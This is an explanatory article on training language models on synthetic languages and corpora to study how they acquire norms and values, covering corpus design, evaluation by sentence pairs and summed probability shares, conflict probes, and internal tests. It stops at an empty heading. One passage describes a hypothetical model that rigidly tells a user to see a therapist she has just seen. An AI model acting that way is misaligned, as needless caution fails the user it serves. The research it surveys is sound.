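# Training language models on synthetic languages to study how they acquire norms and values

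## Why researchers use artificial languages to study learned norms

Researchers train language models on synthetic languages to find out how models pick up rules of behaviour from text. They write the rules, generate text that follows or breaks them in known proportions, train a model on it, and then test which rules the model's output follows. This training text is called a *synthetic corpus*, and it can be produced by a program, a grammar or another language model to the researcher's specification. Psychologists and linguists have worked with artificial languages since the 1960s, mostly to study grammar. More recently, researchers have used the method in AI safety. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) generated short profiles of imaginary people under rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder" to find out what makes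 a model keep to such a rule when its training text also contains many sentences that break it.

Ordinary training data make that kind of question very hard to answer. Modern models often train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In web text, the norm against insulting strangers appears in etiquette columns, moderation notices, novels and court reports, alongside many quarrels in which people ignore it. If a model politely declines to insult someone, the cause could be any of those sources, the large number of them, or a few hundred examples that a company added at the end of training. Retraining the model without the etiquette columns would answer part of the question, but that is rarely affordable at this scale, and outsiders seldom have the data. *PRISM* (2026), for example,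 compared several models before and after an intermediate stage of training. The largest internal changes appeared at the final output layer in one model and on mathematical text in another. Differences in the models' earlier training data might explain this, but the researchers could not check because they had no access to the composition of those data.

Even with full access, researchers would lack a definitive record of the rules behind natural text. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, point out that when a test finds no trace of a grammatical rule in a model, the model may have failed to learn it, the test may be bad, or the rule may never have been an essential part of English. Using a corpus generated from a known grammar eliminates the last possibility.

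Comparing models trained on different natural texts also helps little. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) notes that languages differ in the source of their texts, the amount available and the distribution of words. A difference between two models trained on different languages therefore has several possible causes. The same problem arises with two English corpora. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found that a small model kept a rule about pronouns when it trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, but lost the rule when it trained on web text. Because the two collections differ in many ways, Li and Sreedhar isolated the cause by changing the pronouns that followed girls' names in TinyStories and keeping the rest of the corpus identical byte for byte.

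The same logic works with longer documents. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, used a language model to write each document in four versions, one for each of four imagined worlds. The researchers started with 1,675 scenarios and kept the 1,625 that made sense in all four worlds. Each world had 12,358 training documents, totaling about 11 million words. Small differences in length remain, but the described world is by far the most obvious possible cause of any difference in the resulting models' behavior.

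### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In *next-token prediction*, the training procedure, a program computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

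The training objective rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training data, including how often sentences violate a norm. Suppose that 60 percent of the sentences beginning "Bob works as a" continue with "builder" and 40 percent with something else. If the model gives "builder" the probability *p*, its average loss on that choice is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.67 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.98 at *p* = 0.9.

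Developers usually train language models in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. *Pretraining* is the first and longest stage, and uses a massive and varied body of raw text. *Midtraining* comes next and uses a smaller selection of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition, but according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), this stage keeps the next-token objective and changes the data, often towards high-quality texts on particular subjects. *Fine-tuning* is the last and typically the smallest stage, and uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Laboratory experiments copy this sequence on a smaller scale. Bruijns and colleagues, for example, pretrained on a mixture of rule-following and rule-breaking profiles, then fine-tuned on rule-following ones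 alone.

Chance also affects what a model learns. A model's parameters start at random values, and the training program usually shuffles the examples. The number that fixes these random choices is the *seed*, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. In another experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained a tiny transformer (the network design behind current language models, in which each position in a text can draw on all earlier positions) to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four worked examples before each question showed which of the two to copy. With both tasks in equal proportion throughout training, only 22 of 100 seeds reached 90 percent accuracy on new strings. All 100 did when one task dominated early training and the mixture gradually evened out. A researcher who had run the equal mixture only once would most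 likely have concluded that a network this small cannot learn the tasks.

That result also depends on a *held-out test*, one whose items never appear in training. In the 78 unsuccessful runs, loss on the training strings kept falling while accuracy on new strings stayed near 50 percent, the same as randomly copying the first or last symbol. The networks had evidently memorized their 20,000 training sequences, a failure that training loss alone would not have revealed.

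Researchers can repeat a training run many times when the models are small. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), a study of artificial word orders, reports on 2,000 models. Even a hundred repetitions would be too expensive at the scale of a commercial model.

### Norms and values

Here, a *norm* is a rule for what must be said or done when a condition holds. The content of norms in toy corpora is usually arbitrary, so Bob could just as well be a baker as a builder. A *value* is a more general priority that explains many choices and determines what to do in cases no single learned rule covers.

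*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, provides an everyday example of the difference. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A user writes that she has just come from her therapist and would like help wording an apology to her sister. The model tells her to consider seeing a therapist. It has followed the norm, but its answer doesn't reflect the concern for the user's welfare that presumably motivated the norm. In most conversations the rule and the concern call for the same reply, so only a case where they call for different replies can show which of them the model's behaviour tracks.

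How models learn norms matters in practice to developers. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. They still prefer to cultivate judgment in most matters, partly because they expect values and a few well-understood rules to generalize better than unexplained constraints. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* gives the same reason for replacing an earlier list of standalone principles with a document that explains its reasoning. Controlled training data can help test whether explanations have this effect on a model.

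Toy languages bear only indirectly on how models acquire values. A model that makes Bob a builder has acquired a norm, but the corpus contains nothing about welfare or honesty, so the model can't learn to value either. Bruijns and colleagues call rule-following sentences "aligned", but they specify that the word means satisfying the rules of their task. The nearest thing to a value in such a corpus is a broader regularity that covers many specific rules and also settles cases the training text left open.

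### The main hypotheses

Four compatible hypotheses about what a model learns from its training text recur in this work. The corpus in which 60 percent of the sentences about Bob describe him as a builder is enough to show where their predictions differ.

If *models copy frequencies*, a model trained on that corpus will call Bob a builder about 60 percent of the time. The training loss favours this, and some evidence supports it. In the profile experiment, 40 percent of the training sentences broke a rule, and so did about 40 percent of the sentences the model freely generated. Adults learning artificial languages behave similarly. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) describes an experiment by Schuler and colleagues in which people learned nine invented nouns, some with the plural ending *-ka* and the others with irregular endings. When *-ka* made up 75.5 percent of the plurals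 that learners met, adults used it on 65 percent of new nouns; when it made up 59.2 percent, they used it on 51.7 percent. Children used *-ka* on 91.7 percent of new nouns when five of the nine nouns took it, but on 16.9 percent when only three did, which looks much more like adopting or rejecting a general rule. The frequency hypothesis also doesn't explain how a model extends what it has learned to situations that never occurred in training, since these have no frequency to copy.

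One possible explanation is that models prefer simple or coherent rules. Suppose 60 percent of sentences about Bob call him a builder and the other 40 percent name jobs at random. A model can learn "Bob is a builder" as a single rule but has to memorise each exception separately, so a model with this preference should choose "builder" more than 60 percent of the time. If the exceptions all called him a baker, the advantage would disappear. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 percent, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed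 one systematic false rule, the main experiments found no preference for the truth at any size. Coherence therefore seems to matter, at least in the largest of these models. The reason is less certain. Two further experiments meant to show that compression was responsible failed to do so, and Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the design rather than a finding.

Text also has authors, and an author's habits tend to go together. A writer who gets Bob's job wrong may get other jobs wrong too. A model that *learns kinds of speakers* would use one violation early in a document to predict more of them later, and its rate of rule-following would depend on whose text it appeared to be continuing. Krestnikov cites work by Joshi and colleagues (2024) that links truthfulness in language models to such "personas" in the pretraining data. If this hypothesis is right, training a model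 on one narrow habit could also teach it the habits that usually accompany it. Askell and colleagues worry about this with the therapist rule: the model might come to treat itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs" of the user. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding, and the constitution reports no experiment on that rule.

The remaining hypothesis is that *early training leaves lasting priors*. If so, two models could be trained on the same sentences about Bob in the same overall proportions, receive identical fine-tuning, and still differ because one was trained on the rule-following sentences first. Bruijns and colleagues found such a difference. After fine-tuning, both groups of models produced almost no violations when generating text freely. But when a prompt triggered a particular rule, models whose early training had consisted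 mostly of rule-following text gave less probability to forbidden completions.

Other results suggest limits. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines training on synthetic data before ordinary language training, which is meant to make the later training more efficient. The synthetic data helped when natural text was scarce, but the benefit shrank as the amount of natural text grew. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which repeated an earlier study on six models, found strong evidence that midtraining documents shift a model's behaviour in general, but only weak evidence that they change what the model later learns from fine-tuning, as they would have to do to create a lasting prior.

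### From grammar experiments to small transformers

Some of these disputes are older than language models. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published an experiment on "implicit learning" in which people studied strings of letters from an artificial grammar. The grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any route from start to finish spelled a valid string. *Implicit Learning*, by Reber, Batterink and colleagues, reports that the aim was to create a laboratory analogue of language learning, and that participants became sensitive to the structure of the strings apparently without being aware of it. Many psychologists concluded that people abstract rules unconsciously. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) offered a simpler explanation, that knowledge of common letter pairs was enough to account for performance on the standard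 test. Its participants did very poorly, though better than chance, at rejecting strings in which every pair of neighbouring letters was legal but in the wrong place.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary, then trained a small neural network to predict each next word. The numerical code for each word carried no information about its meaning or part of speech. After six passes through the text, the network's predictions came close to the actual frequencies with which words followed one another. Its internal activity also grouped the words into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate ones. Elman did not train the network to identify these classes. It formed them as it learned to match the frequencies, which is a good reason not to treat copying frequencies and learning general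 structure as opposites.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's design on the grammar that Reber had used with people. Each letter occurs at two places in that grammar, and different letters can follow it at each place, so knowing the letter pairs is not enough. After 60,000 training strings, the network judged 70,000 random strings without an error. The researchers used a simpler grammar to track how the network learned. After 100 passes, it made nearly the same predictions wherever a given letter occurred, roughly as one would expect from Perruchet and Pacteau's account. By about 700 passes, it distinguished the two places. In the same period, psychologists were arguing over whether regular and irregular English past tenses need one mental mechanism or two, a debate that Crocker outlines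 in *Simple Recurrent Networks*.

Later researchers used the same method with different languages. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, list studies that used nested brackets and arithmetic expressions, and trained their own networks on sums and differences such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). Jumelet and Zuidema moved to transformers and to a grammar of about 2.5 million rules, derived from half a million sentences in books, because earlier artificial languages had been much simpler than real ones. The experiments on norms return to smaller languages and models; Li and Sreedhar's model has 11.5 million parameters. Elman's generation tested whether a network could learn a rule at all. The experiments on norms use text that supports several incompatible rules to test which one the model will follow.

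## How the corpora are built and how learning is measured

A small invented language of one-sentence profiles, such as "Bob keeps a cat and works as a builder", can show how these experiments work. It has two norms. The *name rule* requires everyone called Bob to be a builder, and the *parrot rule* requires everyone who keeps a parrot to be a doctor. Both rules apply to a Bob who keeps a parrot, so the researcher gives the parrot rule priority, and this Bob has to be a doctor. Bruijns and colleagues used a larger language of the same kind, with five prioritized rules.

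### Text generated from a grammar

Researchers have the most control over a corpus when a program generates all of it from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, define a context-free grammar as a set of placeholders, a starting placeholder, a vocabulary, and a set of rules for replacing placeholders. "Context-free" means that a replacement doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The probabilistic kind also gives each replacement a probability. Four lines are enough for the profiles, with placeholders in capitals:

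```
PROFILE → NAME keeps a PET and works as a JOB (1/2) | the PET owner named NAME works as a JOB (1/2)
NAME → Ann (1/4) | Bob (1/4) | Carl (1/4) | Dina (1/4)
PET → cat (1/4) | dog (1/4) | lizard (1/4) | parrot (1/4)
JOB → builder (1/11) | doctor (1/11) | baker (1/11) | eight more jobs (1/11 each)
```

The program starts from PROFILE and replaces placeholders at random until only words are left. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the replacements that produced it. For "Bob keeps a parrot and works as a doctor", this is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/11, or 1 in 352. Larger grammars often have placeholders that can occur inside their own replacements, which produces clauses within clauses. Simpler models with a fixed number of states cannot represent such nesting, as *What's in a Tree?* (2026) points out.

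The four lines contain neither norm. They choose a job without regard to the name or the pet, so only one Bob in eleven is a builder. The researcher adds the norms in a second step, by controlling how many profiles of each kind enter the corpus. Suppose the program writes 1,000 profiles for each of the 16 combinations of name and pet, half in each wording, and the researcher then assigns the jobs like this:

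| Person | Training profiles | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, no parrot | 3,000 | 1,500 builder; 150 for each of the ten other jobs |
| Parrot, not Bob | 3,000 | 1,500 doctor; 1,500 baker |
| Bob with a parrot | 500 | 500 doctor |
| Neither | 9,000 | all eleven jobs, equally often |

The researcher holds out the other 500 profiles of a Bob with a parrot, all in the second wording, from training and uses them as a test. Each profile has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each, so the corpus has 155,000 tokens. The name rule's support frequency is 1,500 divided by 155,000, or 9.7 per thousand tokens, and the parrot rule's is 12.9 per thousand. The researcher can change either figure just by rewriting some jobs.

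Keeping the norms out of the grammar also makes mistakes easier to interpret. Bruijns and colleagues distinguish ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones that break a rule. A model that writes "Bob parrot works a" hasn't learned the language. If it instead writes a grammatical sentence in which Bob owns a cat and works as a baker, it has learned the language but broken the name rule.

With only 32 possible prompts, a network could memorize every answer. Bruijns and colleagues made memorization much harder. Their language has nine features, each with four values and two phrasings, and a sentence lists five of the features in any order. That allows about 495 million sentences if no feature repeats. The training set contained 1,200: 400 that followed a rule, 400 that broke one and 400 to which no rule applied.

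A grammar also makes it easy to produce families of languages that differ in one respect. White and Cotterell built theirs with "switches" that reverse the order of particular parts of a sentence, so every language has the same invented words in a different arrangement. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) used five such switches to make 32 languages. It trained models on sentences of three to eight tokens and tested them on longer ones, which they could not have memorized.

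Text generated from a grammar loses the meaning that natural text has. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes an especially clear case, in which the grammar's 2,664 rules come from the structure of real English sentences but arbitrary integers replace the words. A model trained on all 200 million tokens of this text could learn where nouns go in English sentences, but it could not learn facts about the world, such as that dogs bark.

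Design choices that seem minor can also change the conclusion. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, studied languages in which tokens come in pairs, and asked whether nesting the pairs inside one another teaches a network something that helps it with English. Earlier work had used the same token for both members of a pair, as in "5 84 84 5", and found no significant benefit from nesting. Ri and Tsuruoka used different tokens for the two members, because words that depend on each other in real sentences are usually different, and found that nesting did help. They also found that some networks trained on sentences of unrelated tokens later did worse on English than networks with random parameters. They suggest that such text teaches a network to ignore context. A corpus of norms could have the same effect if most of its sentences are random and very few depend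 on a rule.

### Natural text with one feature edited

Researchers can take an existing corpus of real language and change one thing in it. El-Naggar and colleagues note that this preserves realistic properties, but also the many uncontrolled differences within the original text, and that the editing rules may introduce errors. Ri and Tsuruoka add that this method only works for properties that are easy to edit.

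A program can't reliably add the name rule to existing stories. It could search for characters called Bob and change their jobs to "builder", but it would miss a Bob whose job comes up two paragraphs later. If it relabeled a baker, the story would still describe him kneading dough. Li and Sreedhar's pronoun edit avoids most of these problems because it replaces one short word with another and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. They still tested the models' unrelated abilities after every edit. With one version of the corpus, two of these abilities got worse in two of three runs, so they did not count that version's result.

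An edit can also change more than its description suggests. In one experiment, Krestnikov replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version used random names of the same type, and the other used a fixed scheme in which every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and every "France" became "Japan". Both versions are grammatical and false, but random replacement also destroys the pattern of which names occur together, while the fixed scheme largely preserves it. Krestnikov designed the experiment to study this difference, but a similar one could easily go unnoticed in other experiments.

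### Documents written by a language model

Researchers can have a language model write documents about an invented world. They might describe a town where Bobs become builders and parrot owners become doctors, then ask for newspaper reports, diaries and letters from it. Unlike nine-word profiles, these documents could explain why the town has its rules, describe what happened to a Bob who opened a bakery, or state a rule without ever showing anyone follow it. This last option makes it possible to study held-out rules. The corpus of four imagined worlds in *Social Priors* is of this type.

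When a model writes the corpus, the researcher no longer knows the exact counts. The model may fail to apply a rule, or add a geography teacher named Bob because many stories have teachers in them. Its own training will also influence what it writes in ways that nobody specified. The researcher can count again afterwards, but only by finding every relevant passage in free-form prose. The researcher also has to discard text that doesn't fit, as *Social Priors* did with some of its scenarios.

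### Story and school corpora

Repetition is another problem with text from a language model. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) found that models asked for simple children's stories produced very similar ones, even with settings that make the output more random. To vary the stories, they collected about 1,500 words that a three- or four-year-old would know. For each story, a program drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had to use all three. The program also drew a random set of features for the story, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a "moral value".

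Eldan and Li wanted to know whether small models write badly because English is difficult or because ordinary training text covers too many subjects. Trained on their corpus, TinyStories, models with under 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long. In one test story, Jane makes a face after tasting Tom's soup. A model with 28 million parameters continued with Jane calling it too bitter and Tom offering her bread and cheese. GPT-2 XL, an older general model with 1.5 billion parameters, had Tom reply, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter". Eldan and Li wrote about 50 such story openings and used GPT-4 to grade the completions for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. They didn't test norms, but their corpus later made such tests practical because training a model on it usually takes less than a day on one graphics processor.

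Nădaș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026) come closer to the subject of norms in *TF3-RO-50M*, which uses Romanian fables. They started with three million English fables that a language model had written in an earlier stage of their project, using a template with six slots, including a character, a conflict, its resolution and a moral. They then trained a 51.65-million-parameter model from scratch on about a billion tokens of Romanian translations, compressed it to about half the size, and used the smaller model to write three million new fables.

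This project did not test norm learning either, although every fable has a moral. It measured grammatical agreement, the consistency of characters, and a language model's judgements of qualities such as "moral clarity". A model can write a story with a clear moral without having acquired any tendency to act on it. A norm test would need two corpora that were identical except for some of the morals, and new situations in which those morals led to different behaviour. The template would make such corpora fairly easy to produce.

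In *LittleLearner*, the largest of these projects, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) selected existing web text instead of generating new text. Their 88 billion tokens contain only what American children learn up to fifth grade, at about age eleven. Using a language model to label every document would have cost an estimated 46 million dollars, so they used it to label a sample and trained cheaper classifiers on those labels. Other filters removed documents with too many words that people learn after the age of twelve, or with notation such as integral signs. The filters were deliberately strict. On a set of school texts with known grade levels, they rejected everything above fifth grade and about 65 percent of the suitable material.

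Li and colleagues then trained a model with 5 billion parameters on this corpus and an identical model on unfiltered text. The first model's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat was that it is "a cat with two faces". It did about as well as the other model on elementary mathematics but much worse at higher grades. Larger versions of the model, worked examples in the prompt and further training did little to close the gap, even when the further training included advanced problems.

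LittleLearner therefore tests the limits of a model's knowledge and does not test norms. It would suit a study of how a model learns a norm that fifth-graders have never heard of, such as a rule of court procedure. It would be less useful for norms about sharing or telling the truth, because elementary school texts are probably full of them, and the filters did not count or control them.

### Why the norms are arbitrary

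The link between the name Bob and building is arbitrary, and researchers choose such rules on purpose. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can work out a group's norms, using 48 rules of this kind, which it calls "silly norms". Some governed form, such as writing more than 400 words. Others required an invented word, such as "brimble" in place of "because". An agent that writes "brimble" must have learned to do so from the group, because the rule is very unlikely to occur in its pretraining data.

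The name rule would be a poor choice for that experiment. Any model trained on web text has probably seen mentions of the children's television character Bob the Builder, so it might favour the right answer before seeing any profiles. A network that starts from random parameters has no such association, but one rule might still be easier to learn than another for some accidental reason, such as the position of the condition in the sentence. Because the content is arbitrary, the researcher can swap the jobs, or even the conditions, and check that the result stays the same.

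Unlike the norms that matter most in AI safety, such rules have no reasons behind them and nobody gets hurt when a model breaks them, so brimble may have little to do with those norms. Wynn and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that real societies have many arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, and that people enforce them seriously. Citing earlier work, they add that these norms help keep the whole system of rules stable. A model that could only learn rules with an obvious purpose would miss a large part of human social life.

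This is a good argument for counting silly norms as norms. It also supports using them to study how frequency or order affects learning, but only if those effects don't depend on a norm's content, which the argument doesn't show. In ordinary text, cruelty comes with descriptions of pain, anger and punishment, which might help a model learn a rule against it or extend the rule to new cases. The profiles contain no such descriptions, and nobody in them enforces a rule.

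Models seem to have trouble using enforcement even when it is present. In *Reading the Room*, a group of agents refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer that broke their norm. Some of the agents also had personal habits, which the group did not enforce. Newcomers copied both the norm and the habits, and many copied the habits more often. The newcomers learned from records of earlier conversations, and their parameters did not change, so this is not direct evidence about training. But it suggests that including some frequent behaviour that no rule requires would be a useful check in training experiments.

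### Sentence pairs, and why they can mislead

Once a model has trained on the corpus, the simplest test is to compare two versions of a sentence. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good". The researcher supplies "The teacher" and computes the probability of each ending. Researchers often report this as *surprisal*, −log *p*, which is the same quantity as the training loss. The model passes if the correct ending has the lower surprisal, and its score is the proportion of pairs it passes.

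For the name rule, the prompt could be "Bob keeps a cat and works as a", with "builder" as the correct ending and "baker" as the wrong one. Suppose the model has learned only to reproduce the frequencies in the corpus. Half of the Bobs without parrots are builders, so "builder" gets a probability of 0.5. The other half are spread over ten jobs, so "baker" gets 0.05. The surprisals are 0.69 and 3.00, so the model passes, as it would with any of the other nine wrong jobs. It scores 100 percent on a rule that half of its training data violate, although it has no preference for the rule.

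The error is general. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.5 and *N* wrong answers share the rest equally. Each wrong answer then has probability 0.5/*N*, so the correct answer is *N* times as likely as any one of them, or ten times as likely when there are ten. As Krestnikov points out, a model that copies frequencies will therefore rate the correct answer above each wrong one whenever *N* is at least two. The margin depends only on the number of wrong answers.

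The parrot rule shows how misleading sentence pairs can be. Among parrot owners other than Bob, half are doctors and half are bakers. The same model gives each job a probability of 0.5, so chance decides the comparison and the model scores about 50 percent. A researcher who relied on sentence pairs would conclude that the model had learned the name rule perfectly and the parrot rule not at all, even though the corpus supports each rule in exactly half of these profiles.

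Adding more comparisons does not help. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) uses sets of three noun forms and requires the correct one to score higher than both others. This is a sensible test of grammar because the training text is nearly always grammatically correct. In the profile language, though, "builder" would still score higher than each of its ten rivals.

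The solution is to add the wrong answers together. Krestnikov divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and every possible wrong one:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N))

For the name rule, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. The parrot rule also gets 0.5. Both scores match the corpus, so the model shows no preference for either rule. If 60 percent of the Bobs were builders, a score would have to exceed 0.6 to show a preference.

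The choice of measure affects the results of real experiments. Krestnikov's largest main models scored 59.0 percent by summed share, 77.6 percent when the correct solution was compared with only the wrong one that appeared in training, and 87.4 percent by the proportion of pairs passed. An earlier version of the paper based its central argument on a jump in the proportion of pairs passed, from 47 to 79 percent, when the number of false rules rose from one to two. The summed share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, and Krestnikov withdrew the argument.

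The summed share also has problems. Small models give some probability to answers that never occurred in training, which lowers the correct answer's share. When the corpus contained no false rule, that share was 99.7 percent in Krestnikov's largest model but 64.1 percent in the smallest. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. The profile language avoids this by making every job a single token. Finally, the researcher needs a complete list of wrong answers. A grammar supplies one, but no such list exists for a moral decision in a story.

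Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, had already criticized sentence pairs for a related reason. They distinguish whether a model gets the grammar right for any verb, however unlikely, from whether the verbs it would actually produce are correct. They measure the second by summing probabilities, much as Krestnikov does. On one type of sentence, Google's BERT model passed 89 percent of the standard pairs, but only 67 percent when Newman and colleagues tested 980 verbs. Yet 92 percent of the probability it gave to those verbs went to correct forms, because it mostly made mistakes with verbs it was unlikely to use.

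### Conflict probes and their controls

A model can also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. "Doctor" is the most common job in the profile corpus, at 19 percent of all profiles. A model that had learned no rule and simply favoured common words would choose "doctor" for a Bob with a parrot, and so would a model that had learned the priority of the parrot rule. To separate these explanations, the researcher compares "doctor" with "builder" after several prompts:

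| Prompt | Name rule | Parrot rule | Most common job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parrot owner named Bob works as a | builder | doctor | doctor |
| The cat owner named Bob works as a | builder | – | doctor |
| The parrot owner named Ann works as a | – | doctor | doctor |

The prompt about Bob and his parrot is a *conflict probe* for the two rules. In the prompt about his cat, the name rule conflicts with the common word, so a model that merely favours common words will also answer "doctor" there. The prompt about Ann is an *agreeing control*, because the parrot rule and the common word both favour "doctor". A model that fails it hasn't learned enough of the language for its other answers to be very informative.

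Li and Sreedhar tested their pronoun rule with sentence openings such as "Sue cried because" and "Tom cried because". After the first, "she" matches the name, but "he" is more common in the corpus. After the second, "he" both matches the name and is more common. They scored the Sue items only if the model still solved the Tom items, so that a low score would mean it had stopped following the rule, not that it had lost the ability to use pronouns. They also set their thresholds before looking at the results, which kept them from choosing a threshold that would make a rule look learned.

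Besides counting correct answers, Li and Sreedhar averaged the difference log P(she) − log P(he) over many prompts. This *margin* is positive when the model favours the word the rule requires over the more common one, and it can reveal gradual changes before the model's choice flips. If the profile model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "builder" 0.3 for the Bob with a parrot, the margin in favour of the parrot rule is log 2, or 0.69. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003 would give the same margin, so the researcher should also check that the two answers together account for most of the probability.

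A conflict probe measures different things depending on the corpus. Here the training data include 500 profiles of Bobs with parrots, all doctors and all in the first wording. The test uses the second wording, so it checks whether the model applies the priority shown in training to new sentences. If the researcher had removed all of these profiles, the corpus would not indicate which rule has priority. Neither answer would be a mistake, and the probe would show which rule influenced the model more.

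### Free generation and targeted prompts

Researchers can also let the model generate text freely and count the rule violations. Bruijns and colleagues sampled 500 sentences from each model and compared the results with those from 250 targeted prompts, 50 per rule. Each prompt met one rule's condition and stopped just before the word the rule determines. No training sentence contained any of these prompts.

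Free generation shows how a model normally behaves, but it can easily miss failures in rare situations. Bobs with parrots make up 3.2 percent of the profile corpus, so a model that copies the corpus frequencies will produce about 16 in 500 sentences. If it breaks the priority rule in a fifth of those cases, the sample will contain about three violations, or 0.6 percent of all sentences. With fifty targeted prompts about Bobs with parrots, the measured failure rate would be near 20 percent.

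The scoring can also hide failures. Bruijns and colleagues count a sentence as following the rules if it doesn't mention the feature that a rule determines. This is reasonable, since a profile of Bob that leaves out his job doesn't break the name rule, but it means a model could lower its violation rate just by mentioning jobs less often. Targeted prompts prevent this by asking for the job directly.

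Targeted prompts have the opposite weakness, since they may put a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, just as a long list of verbs includes many that BERT would rarely use. A failure there matters a great deal if users can create the situation, but much less otherwise. The two tests measure different things, so an experiment that reports only one of them leaves out part of the model's behaviour.

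### Tests inside the network

Researchers can't tell from correct answers how a network arrived at them, so they interfere with its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. In an *ablation*, they remove some of this information and see what changes. Attention is the mechanism by which one position in a text draws on another. Bruijns and colleagues blocked the attention from the last word of a prompt to the word that triggers a rule. In the profile language, this would mean blocking the path from the final "a" in "Bob keeps a cat and works as a" to "Bob". If the probability of "builder" falls sharply, the network was using that path to follow the name rule.

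In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on the prompt about Bob and saves the activations of one component. The researcher then runs the network on the same prompt about Ann, to whom no rule applies, and replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the network now predicts "builder", the component carries enough information to trigger the name rule.

Researchers often express the effect as a proportion:

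recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

If accuracy is 98 percent on the original ("clean") prompts, 4 percent on the altered ("corrupted") prompts and 51 percent after patching, the recovery is (51 − 4)/(98 − 4) = 47/94, or one half.

Ablation and patching can seem to give conflicting results. In the copying experiment by Bruijns and colleagues, removing the second attention layer from one group of networks left accuracy on copying the last symbol at 99.1 percent, so the layer was evidently unnecessary for that task. But patching two of the layer's inputs in corrupted runs restored accuracy completely, so the layer could also do the task, and the networks had two routes to the same answer. A researcher who used only ablation would have missed the route through this layer, and one who used only patching might have concluded that the networks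 depended on it.

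## How often a rule must appear to be learned and kept

The profile corpus contains 9.7 examples of the name rule per thousand tokens. Rules in natural text may have far fewer, and they often compete with a more common pattern. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, measured the effect of such competition. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so they could count how often each verb form had occurred, and then tested whether the model matched verbs to singular and plural subjects in grammatical nonsense sentences. It chose the wrong form 15.6 percent of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6 percent when they had not, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of word pairs. But the error rate rose from 2.2 percent when the correct form was at least 16 times as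 common as the wrong one to 62.5 percent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. The researchers also changed these frequencies in the training data and confirmed that they were a cause of the errors.

Tests of finished models can't show whether a model never learned a rule or learned it and lost it. Li and Sreedhar tested their much smaller model throughout its training, so they could see when it learned the pronoun rule and when it lost it.

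### A rule that appears and then disappears

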